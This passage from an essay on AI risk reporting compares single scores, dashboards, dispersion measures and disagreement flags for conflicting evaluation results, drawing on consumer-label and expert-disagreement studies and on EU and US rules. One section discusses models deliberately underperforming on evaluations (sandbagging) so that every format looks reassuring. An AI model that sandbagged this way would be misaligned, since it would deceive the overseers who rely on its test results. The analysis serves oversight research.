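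Parts of the Mythos 5 card fit this model well. On the RNA task, for example, Anthropic reports the time limits, the number of attempts, the two levels set in advance and the human participants' scores. These details let readers judge how much weight to give the result without relying on Anthropic's opinion.

A standard for benchmarks can't do the same for the CB-2 verdict, because the strongest evidence on both sides came from exercises with people. *STREAM* also doesn't prescribe how much weight a benchmark should get relative to a trial or a red team's opinion. Anthropic could describe every automated test in full and readers still couldn't tell why two weaknesses outweighed the success of the generalist teams. To let them check that step, Anthropic would have to set levels for the human exercises, and state which combination of results would count as crossing the threshold, before running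 the exercises.

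## What readers understand and decide from each format

Readers of the Mythos 5 card could find most of the conflicting evidence on new weapons if they read far enough. Nobody appears to have tested whether they would have understood it better, or decided differently, if Anthropic had presented it as a dashboard or a flag.

The closest thing to such a test is a survey of people who used the Systemic Risk Index, the public dashboard of benchmark grades. Emmerson and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of 21 volunteers (people who were easy to reach). The volunteers explored the dashboard freely, then rated 13 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The table shows how many chose 4 or 5 for each of six statements.

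| Statement, in short | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing the worst case or the average | 17 |
| I can easily find the source, method and limits behind a score | 15 |
| I understand how that choice can change how I interpret a ranking | 14 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't establish safety | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

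At least 10 of the 21 therefore felt they understood the score without being sure what it left out. This is a concern for any format that puts a summary grade at the top, because readers who feel they understand the grade have little reason to read further.

The survey can't show whether a dashboard is better than the alternatives, because nobody saw another format. Emmerson and colleagues asked people how well they thought they understood, but didn't test their understanding or ask them to make a decision. The Index contains only benchmarks, so the volunteers never saw a benchmark conflict with a trial. Even if the 21 volunteers had been a random sample, the share of all users who understood the score's limits could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%.

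Researchers have done much more work on how people read food labels, compare hospitals and react to experts who disagree.

### One grade or several colours on food

The choice between a single risk score and a dashboard resembles the choice between two kinds of food label. France's Nutri-Score gives each product one grade, from a green A to a red E. Britain's multiple traffic lights give each main nutrient its own colour, so a yoghurt can be green for fat and red for sugar.

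*A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Relative Effectiveness* (Finkelstein, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared Nutri-Score with traffic-light labels in an experimental online grocery shop in Singapore. Each participant shopped three times, with no label, Nutri-Score and traffic lights in random order. Participants knew there was up to a one-in-three chance that they would have to pay for an order and receive the food. The researchers expected Nutri-Score to improve diets more than traffic lights, partly because a mixture of good and bad colours might leave shoppers torn. They analysed orders from 147 people.

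| Change compared with no label | Nutri-Score | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Diet quality (maximum 90, average 41.8 without labels) | +1.09 | +1.16 |
| Average Nutri-Score of the basket (maximum 5, average 3.41 without labels) | +0.33 | No significant change |
| Calories per serving | No significant change | −20 |
| Sugar bought in drinks | No significant change | −67 g |

Each food label mostly improved what it showed. Shoppers who saw a grade bought food with better grades, and shoppers who saw calories bought fewer calories. Both labels also slightly improved overall diet quality, which neither displayed, with no significant difference between them. If boards behave the same way, a developer that reports a single risk score will lead its board to make decisions that improve the score, which is a problem if the formula is poor.

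Nutri-Score does better in tests of understanding. In *Comparison of appropriateness of Nutri-Score and other front-of-pack nutrition labels*, 814 Moroccans ranked foods by nutritional quality before and after seeing one of five labels. Nutri-Score produced the largest improvement. The odds of improving were about 2.5 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 4.1) as with Reference Intakes, a label that lists amounts without grading them. *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, a review, concludes that Nutri-Score frequently beats other labels at helping people rank products but only modestly improves what they buy.

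The ranking task favours a single grade, because the grade is already a ranking. Separate colours would probably have worked better if the researchers had asked which yoghurt contained the least sugar. People who understand the grade also don't necessarily make better purchases. Nutri-Score's originators ran three trials of simulated shopping with students, people on low incomes and heart patients, according to *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System along the Reasoning for Scientific Substantiation*. In the original study, baskets chosen with Nutri-Score contained fewer calories and less saturated fat, but their overall nutritional score was not significantly better than with no label.

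These food-label results carry over poorly to regulators, who may spend days on a report and can ask for the figures behind it. Researchers can also check whether people rank foods correctly because nutritionists have an accepted way of scoring them, whereas AI evaluators have no accepted formula for combining benchmark and trial results. The tendency to act on whatever the label displays seems more likely to carry over to experts, especially if their organisation judges them by the displayed number.

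### Fewer figures about hospitals

People who favour short reports often cite the psychologist Ellen Peters. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007), in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, studied how people choose between hospitals. A conference summary by Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) describes three experiments with 303 working-age adults. In one, people who received less information understood the important figures better and more often chose a higher-quality hospital. In another, more people chose well when the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate. In the third, people found numbers easier when higher meant better, as with nurses per 100 patients rather than patients per nurse.

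In the "Less is more" study, Peters and colleagues removed information that was not about quality of care, such as the number of beds (Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins, 2014, *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act*). They did not merge the measures of quality. The finding therefore supports leaving irrelevant panels off a dashboard, but not averaging a benchmark and a trial that both bear on the question.

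Later experiments led by Peters tested whether it helps to tell people how good or bad a number is. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that 54% of participants chose a higher-quality health plan when they saw its numbers in context, compared with 39% of those who saw the numbers alone. Among older adults, the figures were 54% and 35%. An AI evaluator can do something similar by printing the threshold next to each result, so that a reader who sees "76%" also knows that the developer would start to worry at 80%.

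The number of figures may matter less than Peters's first experiment suggests. In *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012) showed 414 Dutch people 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals. The amount of information slightly affected how well people understood it but had no effect on which hospital they chose. Age and literacy affected understanding more. But the researchers made one hospital equal to or better than the others on everything they counted, so participants never had to weigh a good result against a bad one.

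A British experiment, which LSE reports had 1,200 participants in 2009, came closer to the problem of conflicting evidence. The instructions, published by The King's Fund, warned people that hospitals that did well on some indicators usually did badly on others, and told them to expect trade-offs. *Choosing a high-quality hospital*, by Boyce, Dixon and colleagues, concludes that people found this difficult and that the way the information was presented affected their decisions, though not always as expected.

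The researchers also tried several ways of helping people choose. According to IESE Insight, more people picked a high-quality hospital when they received feedback on their first choice and were asked to reconsider it, but the benefit did not necessarily last once the feedback stopped. Another group had to think about what mattered to them and how much hospitals vary. Fewer of them were very satisfied with their choice, and they did worst on a similar task a few weeks later. So asking a board to think about its priorities may not be enough to help it weigh a dashboard well.

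Single ratings seem to influence what people choose outside the laboratory. The American government added a rating of one to five stars to its nursing-home reports in 2008 because the separate indicators often conflicted. *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* cites an evaluation that linked the change to more demand for the top-rated homes and less for the lowest-rated. This is good evidence that people act on a summary, but it doesn't show that they chose better where a home's indicators conflicted, because the evaluation used the stars to define which homes were best.

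Safety staff would probably gain less from simplification than the public would. Peters and colleagues found the largest benefits among people who were less comfortable with numbers. In a related experiment, less numerate people thought a side effect was riskier when it was described as affecting "10 of 100" patients than when it was described as affecting "10 percent", whereas highly numerate people rated the risk the same either way.

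Experts can also be given too much information. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett, in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*, describe a study in which horse-racing handicappers predicted winners using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. Their confidence rose as they received more, but their accuracy did not. A specialist reading a dashboard with 40 panels could likewise become more certain without becoming more accurate.

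### When experts disagree

Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%. Two others disagree, and one says 30% while the other says 50%. Both pairs span the same range, but people tend to prefer the pair that agrees.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found in three studies that people preferred ambiguous evidence to conflicting evidence. It also found that they considered conflicting sources less credible. But the preference almost disappeared when the possible outcome was bad, as it usually is in a report on dangerous capabilities.

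*Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) reports that later studies generally found the same preference, and cites experiments by Laure Cabantous. Her work is especially relevant because she studied insurers, who assess risks for a living. In one experiment, Cabantous and colleagues found that American insurers tended to charge more for flood and hurricane cover when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on a range, but less for fire cover.

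In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) tested whether the preference holds when people can see exactly where the experts disagree. They asked 470 North American adults to imagine running a gallery that had received collections of 20 artworks, some possibly fake. Pairs of experts had assessed the works. One pair might both be unsure about some of the works, while another pair disagreed about the same number. Participants chose which pair they would hire again.

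| How participants saw the assessments | Preferred the unsure pair | Preferred the disagreeing pair |
|---|---|---|
| As a summary of the totals | 65% | 35% |
| Work by work | 57% | 43% |

In a second study, which used imaginary weather forecasts, the 567 participants also clearly preferred forecasters who were unsure to forecasters whose models disagreed. They still did after seeing what the weather had been. Neither study paid participants for choosing well, so they had little reason to think hard.

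This gives evaluators an incentive to describe a conflict as a range. In the earlier example of the specialists and the trial, an evaluator who wrote "a rise between 2 and 40 points" might seem more credible than one who reported the disagreement. But the range would make a 20-point rise look plausible, even though 20 points is well outside the trial's interval and only half the specialists' estimate. The gallery results suggest that a flag might hurt the evaluator's credibility less if it shows exactly where the sources differ, though the gap between 65% and 57% is small.

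Reporting a conflict may also change how dangerous readers think a model is. When Smithson and colleagues asked participants for the number of genuine artworks, they took the lower of two experts' totals in 34% of cases when they saw a summary of the disagreement and in 44% when they saw it work by work. Safety staff who reacted the same way would lean towards the more alarming source, and a dashboard or a detailed flag would make them more cautious than a summary would.

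By contrast, *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* notes that people who believe scientists disagree about climate change are less willing to support action against it. This may be because climate policy is expensive and doubt provides a reason to wait, whereas a participant gives up nothing by assuming that an imaginary painting is fake. A company about to release a model is in a position more like the climate case, so a flag without a required response could make it less cautious.

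People can also see a conflict where none exists. Smithson's *Conflict and Ambiguity* asked 395 adults to compare pairs of estimates given as ranges. They saw conflict even when one range lay entirely inside the other and both had the same midpoint. Readers of a dashboard might likewise see a conflict between a trial that estimates a rise of 10 points, with an interval from 5 to 15, and a smaller trial that estimates the same rise, with an interval from 0 to 20. Evaluators should therefore state when they have checked for a conflict and found none.

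Unlike the people in these experiments, regulators can ask two experts why they disagree. But regulators may still start by assuming that one expert is unreliable, even when both could be right.

### Ranges and words

Readers can also misread a label such as "low agreement" or "High". The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Smithson (2015) describes a study in which people in 24 countries said what probabilities they thought such phrases in the IPCC's reports meant. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase brought the answers closer to the intended meaning but did not fully correct them.

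Smithson also compared people's best estimates of the probability a phrase meant with the lowest and highest probabilities they thought it could mean. About three quarters of the best estimates were within 5 percentage points of the middle of that range. Participants in the gallery experiment were much more likely to choose the pessimistic end when the experts were unsure or disagreed. In both cases, people could reduce a range to one number when asked. Someone who reads that model A scores "0.55, from 0.15 in the trial to 0.95 on the benchmark" may therefore remember only 0.55, or only 0.95. Specialists in a company or a regulator can look up a term's definition, but they still have to brief ministers and executives who may not look it up.

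### An experiment with expert readers

A direct test would give expert readers the same conflicting evidence in each of the four formats and score their decisions. It could follow the design of research on choosing a doctor. *How do consumers respond when presented with novel doctor performance information?* used a working mock website with 12 fictional doctors and varied the content and presentation between seven groups. An AI version could use fictional models and recruit regulators' technical staff, company safety staff and outside evaluators as readers.

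Such readers are scarce, so each should judge several cases, just as each shopper in Singapore used several labels. Suppose one format leads to sound decisions 50% of the time and another 65%. If each person judged only one case, the researchers would need about 170 people per format, or 680 across four formats, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged eight cases, two in each format, about 85 people would provide the same number of decisions. The chance of detecting the difference would be about the same if each person's decisions were largely independent.

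For model A, the four versions might look like this:

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Single score | 0.55, where 1.0 is the threshold |
| Dashboard | All three results, with their thresholds, intervals, dates and model versions |
| Score with dispersion | 0.55, from 0.15 in the trial to 0.95 on the benchmark |
| Disagreement flag | The benchmark and the trial conflict, the trial used an earlier version, and running the benchmark on that version would help explain why |

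The flag in this experiment should not include any instruction to apply safeguards. Otherwise readers could make good decisions just by obeying that instruction, and the researchers would not learn whether readers had understood the conflict in the evidence.

The eight cases should include real conflicts, results that measure different quantities, differences that chance could explain, and results that agree but leave a dangerous effect possible, as model B's do. The benchmark should suggest more danger than the trial in some conflicts and less in others, so that readers who always chose caution or always trusted trials would do badly on some cases.

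For each case, readers would choose between releasing the model, releasing it with stronger safeguards and ordering another test. They would also estimate the probability that the model had crossed the threshold and identify any conflicting results. They should first estimate this probability before seeing the evidence, because their prior opinions may affect their answers more than the format does. Many forecasters similarly kept their outbreak estimates after the laboratory trial.

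To score the decisions, the researchers could generate the test results from a simulation in which they know how often each kind of test is wrong, then calculate the correct probability of danger for each case. Suppose a decision loses 10 points for missing a danger and 1 point for adding unnecessary safeguards, and the safeguards always work. If the correct probability is 25%, releasing the model without safeguards loses 2.5 points on average, and adding them loses 0.75. A further test that settled the question would be the best choice if the penalty for delay were less than 0.75 points. People will disagree about these penalties, so the researchers should check whether the same format does best under several sets of them.

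Finally, the researchers should let readers open the full results and question the evaluators, then decide again. If the original format no longer affected readers' decisions, the choice of format would matter mainly for the public and for officials in a hurry. But some readers who had seen only the score of 0.55 might not ask anything, in which case the format would affect even experts with access to all the evidence.

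## Which format can trigger action and withstand selective reporting

An experiment that scores readers' decisions needs a penalty for each kind of mistake. A developer needs the same penalties to work out whether a disagreement is worth resolving. Suppose p is the probability that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the developer releases the model without stronger safeguards, its expected loss is p times the cost of a missed danger. If it adds the safeguards, and they always work, its expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Adding them is the better choice when:

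p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

In the earlier example of a conflicting benchmark and trial, the probability was 3.6%, 10% or 25%, depending on which result deserved less weight, and the average was 12.9%. The 4.8% line falls between the two lowest estimates, so finding out which case is correct could change the decision. At 100 to 1, all three estimates are above the line, so the developer should add the safeguards whichever study is right.

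The value of information is how much an investigation would reduce the expected loss, averaged over its possible findings. The table gives this value for a month-long investigation that would identify the correct case, in units where the loss from a false alarm is 1.

| Cost of a missed danger | Add safeguards above | Best choice at 12.9% | Finding that would change it | Value of the month's work |
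|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | No added safeguards | None | 0 |
| 5 | 16.7% | No added safeguards | 25% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 9.1% | Add safeguards | 3.6% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 4.8% | Add safeguards | 3.6% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.0% | Add safeguards | None | 0 |

At 20 to 1, the work would reduce the expected loss by only 8% of the loss from a false alarm. It has a one-in-three chance of leading the developer to drop the safeguards, and even then the expected loss would fall only from 0.96 to 0.71, because 3.6% is not far below the line. At 10 to 1, work on the same disagreement would reduce the expected loss by more than twice as much. A developer should therefore check how far the estimates are from the line, as well as whether they fall on both sides of it.

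Even at 100 to 1, a test that proved a model safe would be valuable, because the developer could drop unnecessary safeguards. Settling how much weight the two existing studies deserve would not prove the model safe.

The calculation works only with probabilities. Model A's "0.55, from 0.15 in the trial to 0.95 on the benchmark" can't be compared with a 4.8% line because those figures are fractions of test thresholds. A dashboard or a flag can't be compared with that line either, unless someone estimates how likely the danger is given the conflicting evidence.

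### The mean, any indicator, or a named person

Most developers will want a simpler rule than a full probability model. They could act when the mean of the indicators crosses a threshold, or when any single indicator crosses its own threshold.

If a developer acts whenever any one indicator crosses its threshold, adding indicators produces more false alarms. Suppose there are ten independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when the model is safe. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a safe model would trigger action about 40% of the time.

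The table compares this rule with some alternatives, assuming normally distributed noise and two kinds of dangerous model. The first kind scores 2.5 standard deviations above a safe model on one of the ten indicators, and the second scores one standard deviation above it on all ten.

| Rule | Safe model triggers it | Danger strong on one indicator | Danger slight on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any indicator over its line | 40% | 88% | 95% |
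| Two or more over their lines | 9% | 31% | 78% |
| Any indicator, with stricter lines | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Mean over its own line | 5% | 20% | 94% |

The mean works well when a danger slightly affects every test, but poorly when the effect is concentrated in one test. Stricter thresholds solve the false-alarm problem, but the developer would then miss at least half of the dangerous models.

Acting when any indicator raises an alarm can be worthwhile even with a 40% false-alarm rate. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and a missed danger counts as a loss of 20. If the danger is strong on one indicator, this rule has an expected loss of 0.61 per model, compared with 1.65 for acting on the mean and 0.90 for adding safeguards to every model without testing. If the danger is slight on all ten indicators, acting on the mean is better, with an expected loss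 of 0.17 compared with 0.46. The developer therefore has to decide which kind of danger it expects.

The 40% figure also assumes that false alarms on the ten benchmarks are independent. Benchmarks with similar questions would tend to cross their thresholds together, and if all ten were exact copies, the false alarm rate would be 5%. A developer can estimate the true rate by running all its tests on older models that it has good reason to consider safe.

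A disagreement flag allows a third rule, under which a named reviewer must decide what to do and explain why when one indicator crosses its threshold and others are far below theirs. The reviewer can dismiss false alarms that an automatic rule would act on, but may also dismiss real ones. Suppose the reviewer correctly dismisses three quarters of the false alarms in the example where the danger is strong on one indicator. The review reduces the expected loss only if the reviewer wrongly dismisses fewer than about 15% of the real alarms. A reviewer under pressure to meet a release date could easily dismiss more than that.

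The choice of reviewer is therefore part of the rule. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* belongs to a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. It describes at least one executive who monitors risk management and has no responsibility for research or products, and a board committee that oversees the process. Such an executive would be a better choice to resolve a flag than the head of the team that built the model.

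### How rarely developers state trigger levels

Each of these rules needs a level set in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) looked for such levels in the safety frameworks of 12 developers. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which come from SaferAI's earlier proposal for pairing capability indicators with safeguard indicators.

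Eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or below for setting numerical capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was an exception. It was set at progress equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No developer scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users get round a model's refusals.

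No developer expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability it would accept. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the probability a company would accept is nearer to 1% or 17%, or which disagreements should change its decisions.

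Stelling and colleagues also found that frameworks often left major decisions open, with phrases such as "may consider", and did not make clear who had the final say. Only Anthropic documented a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and the median score on that criterion was 0%. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model without them, so their trigger levels depend partly on what other companies do.

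The scores rate written frameworks, and a company may do more than its framework commits it to. For example, Anthropic set levels for the automated tests of Mythos 5 and published them in the system card, but the assessment would not have counted these levels. The benchmark is SaferAI's own, and SaferAI helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. The assessment covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. These limits cast little doubt on the finding about numerical thresholds, because anyone can check whether a published framework contains a number.

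### How selective reporting works under each format

A developer that wants a reassuring result from a single score can choose the weights after seeing the evidence. The overall scores from Stelling and colleagues show how sensitive a ranking can be to the weights, although nothing suggests that they chose theirs to favour anyone. They weight four dimensions equally, which puts Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). Doubling the weight of risk treatment, where Google DeepMind did better, would reverse the order, with Google DeepMind at 21.8% and Meta at 21.0%. AI Lab Watch's assessment, which used broader evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Readers can check how much the weights matter because the researchers published the score for each dimension, but they could not do so if a developer published only its total.

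A developer can choose which results a dashboard shows. Suppose a model is exactly at a threshold, so that a noisy test has an even chance of putting it below. If the developer runs five such tests and displays only the lowest result, the chance that the dashboard shows a result below the threshold rises from 50% to 97%. Every displayed figure would be accurate, so readers could detect the omission only if they knew which tests the developer ran.

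A developer can add similar tests to lower a measure of dispersion, as in the earlier example of model A, or use a large spread to make a warning look inconclusive. Two tests with results of 1.1 and 1.0 times their thresholds have a mean of 1.05, a fairly clear warning. Adding a small pilot study with a result of 0.1 lowers the mean to 0.73 and raises the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.55. The developer could then report that the evidence is too mixed to justify action.

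A flag makes it harder to conceal a conflict, but the developer can still decide afterwards which source is decisive. It can dismiss an alarming benchmark by saying that benchmarks don't reflect real work, or an alarming trial by saying that the participants were unusually skilled. Either argument may be correct for a particular model, so a critic would find it hard to prove bias from one decision, but a series of decisions is stronger evidence. If the alarming and the reassuring source were equally likely to be right each time, a fair reviewer would side with the reassuring one in all six of six conflicts only 1.6% of the time. Such a record would justify questioning the developer, though a good reason, such as a benchmark that is known to be saturated, could also explain it.

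Results can also be too low before anyone reports them. Evaluators may use weak prompts or too little computing time, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose this lowered model A's benchmark score from 76% to 44%:

| | True performance | Suppressed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, as a share of its threshold | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Mean of the three results | 0.55 | 0.42 |
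| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Disagreement flag | Yes | No |

If suppression affects all tests equally, every format becomes more reassuring, and the flag disappears because the sources no longer conflict. A flag would help only if suppression affected some tests more than others, for example if an outside team got a much higher score on the same benchmark. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 developers on whether they explained how their testing would bring out everything a real attacker could get from a model. Five developers scored 0%, while OpenAI scored 90%.

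### Setting the rule in advance and having outsiders check it

Preregistration (recording a plan before seeing the results) can prevent much of this selection. The developer would record the weights, the list of tests and the cut-offs for a flag. It would also record which source it would trust more if sources conflicted, and what finding would change its mind.

Developers test unfinished versions of a model during training, so a company that records the weights for its risk score a week before the final evaluation may already know which weights would produce a low score. Depositing the plan with a regulator or outside evaluator before training begins would be safer. The previous model's results would still give the company some idea of what to expect, which is one reason for outsiders to review the plan itself.

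A developer may also have good reasons to change its plan, such as mistakes discovered in a benchmark's answer key. It could then report the result under both the original and the revised plan. The change matters little if both plans lead to the same decision, but if they don't, the developer has to defend the revision.

Outside reviewers can provide checks that preregistration cannot, such as repeating a benchmark with better prompts, comparing the published results with a complete log of the tests, and applying a flagging rule themselves. To do this, they need access to unpublished results and to a version of the model without safeguards, as well as the freedom to publish what they find. Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 developers a score of 0% for committing not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

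The European Commission's code gives independent evaluators some protection. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one, its developer must give them free access to it after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It must also arrange independent testing before release, unless the model is similarly safe or a serious search finds no qualified evaluator. If the search finds no one, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

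### What European and American rules require

The European Commission's code does not favour any of the four formats. A developer may express its estimate of a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate form, and the estimate can be in words. The code also gives no formula for combining benchmark results with trial results.

It is stricter about decisions. For each of the main risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, a developer must define measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also apply a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that its tests understated the model's abilities, and may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If model A's developer treated the conflict between the benchmark and the trial as such uncertainty and set a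 margin of 10%, the benchmark result of 0.95 would be high enough to require a response.

Developers choose how much risk they accept. CSET argues that defining the criteria in advance at least prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a deployment decision. But the code allows a developer to confirm its framework as late as two weeks before it releases a model, when it may already have many of the test results. A developer can also update its framework later, though it must record how and why it did so and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

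The code also contains a version of the "any indicator" rule. A developer can skip some duties, including independent testing, if a new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark. If this were applied literally, a new model that was exactly as capable as the earlier one would have an even chance of failing on each benchmark, and would pass ten independent benchmarks only about once in a thousand attempts. The code avoids this by disregarding negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, so someone must judge what is minor.

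Regulators receive far more evidence than the public. By the time of release, a developer normally has to send the AI Office a report with all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, an explanation of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also justify its decision to proceed and describe what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is close to what critics such as Mowshowitz wanted from Anthropic. But the developer has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore have enough material for a full dashboard while the public sees a single verdict.

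*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the third US state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the only one of the three to require an annual independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audits from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

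The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so an auditor would not have to decide whether model A is dangerous. The law's reporting section doesn't specify how to present conflicting evidence. It requires machine-readable summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results, which could help outsiders build their own dashboards. A developer that summarised its results as "below the threshold" might satisfy this requirement without mentioning that a benchmark and a trial disagreed.

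Two other provisions could affect how developers report conflicting evidence. One bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A verdict that concealed a strong contrary result might break this rule, but the developer could argue that it had honestly considered the result unreliable. The other requires a developer to comply with its own published framework. If the framework included a flagging rule, preset weights or a fixed list of tests, the auditor would have to check whether the developer had followed it. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer could avoid the risk of being penalized for breaking such rules by leaving them out of its framework, since the law requires it to describe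 its thresholds but not to explain what it will do when the evidence conflicts.

California has also begun to regulate outside reviewers. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and another that creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence. He approved the first on 9 September, according to GovBuddy (2026). Standards for auditors would make an outside check of a flag or score more credible, but the auditor would still need a rule to check it against.
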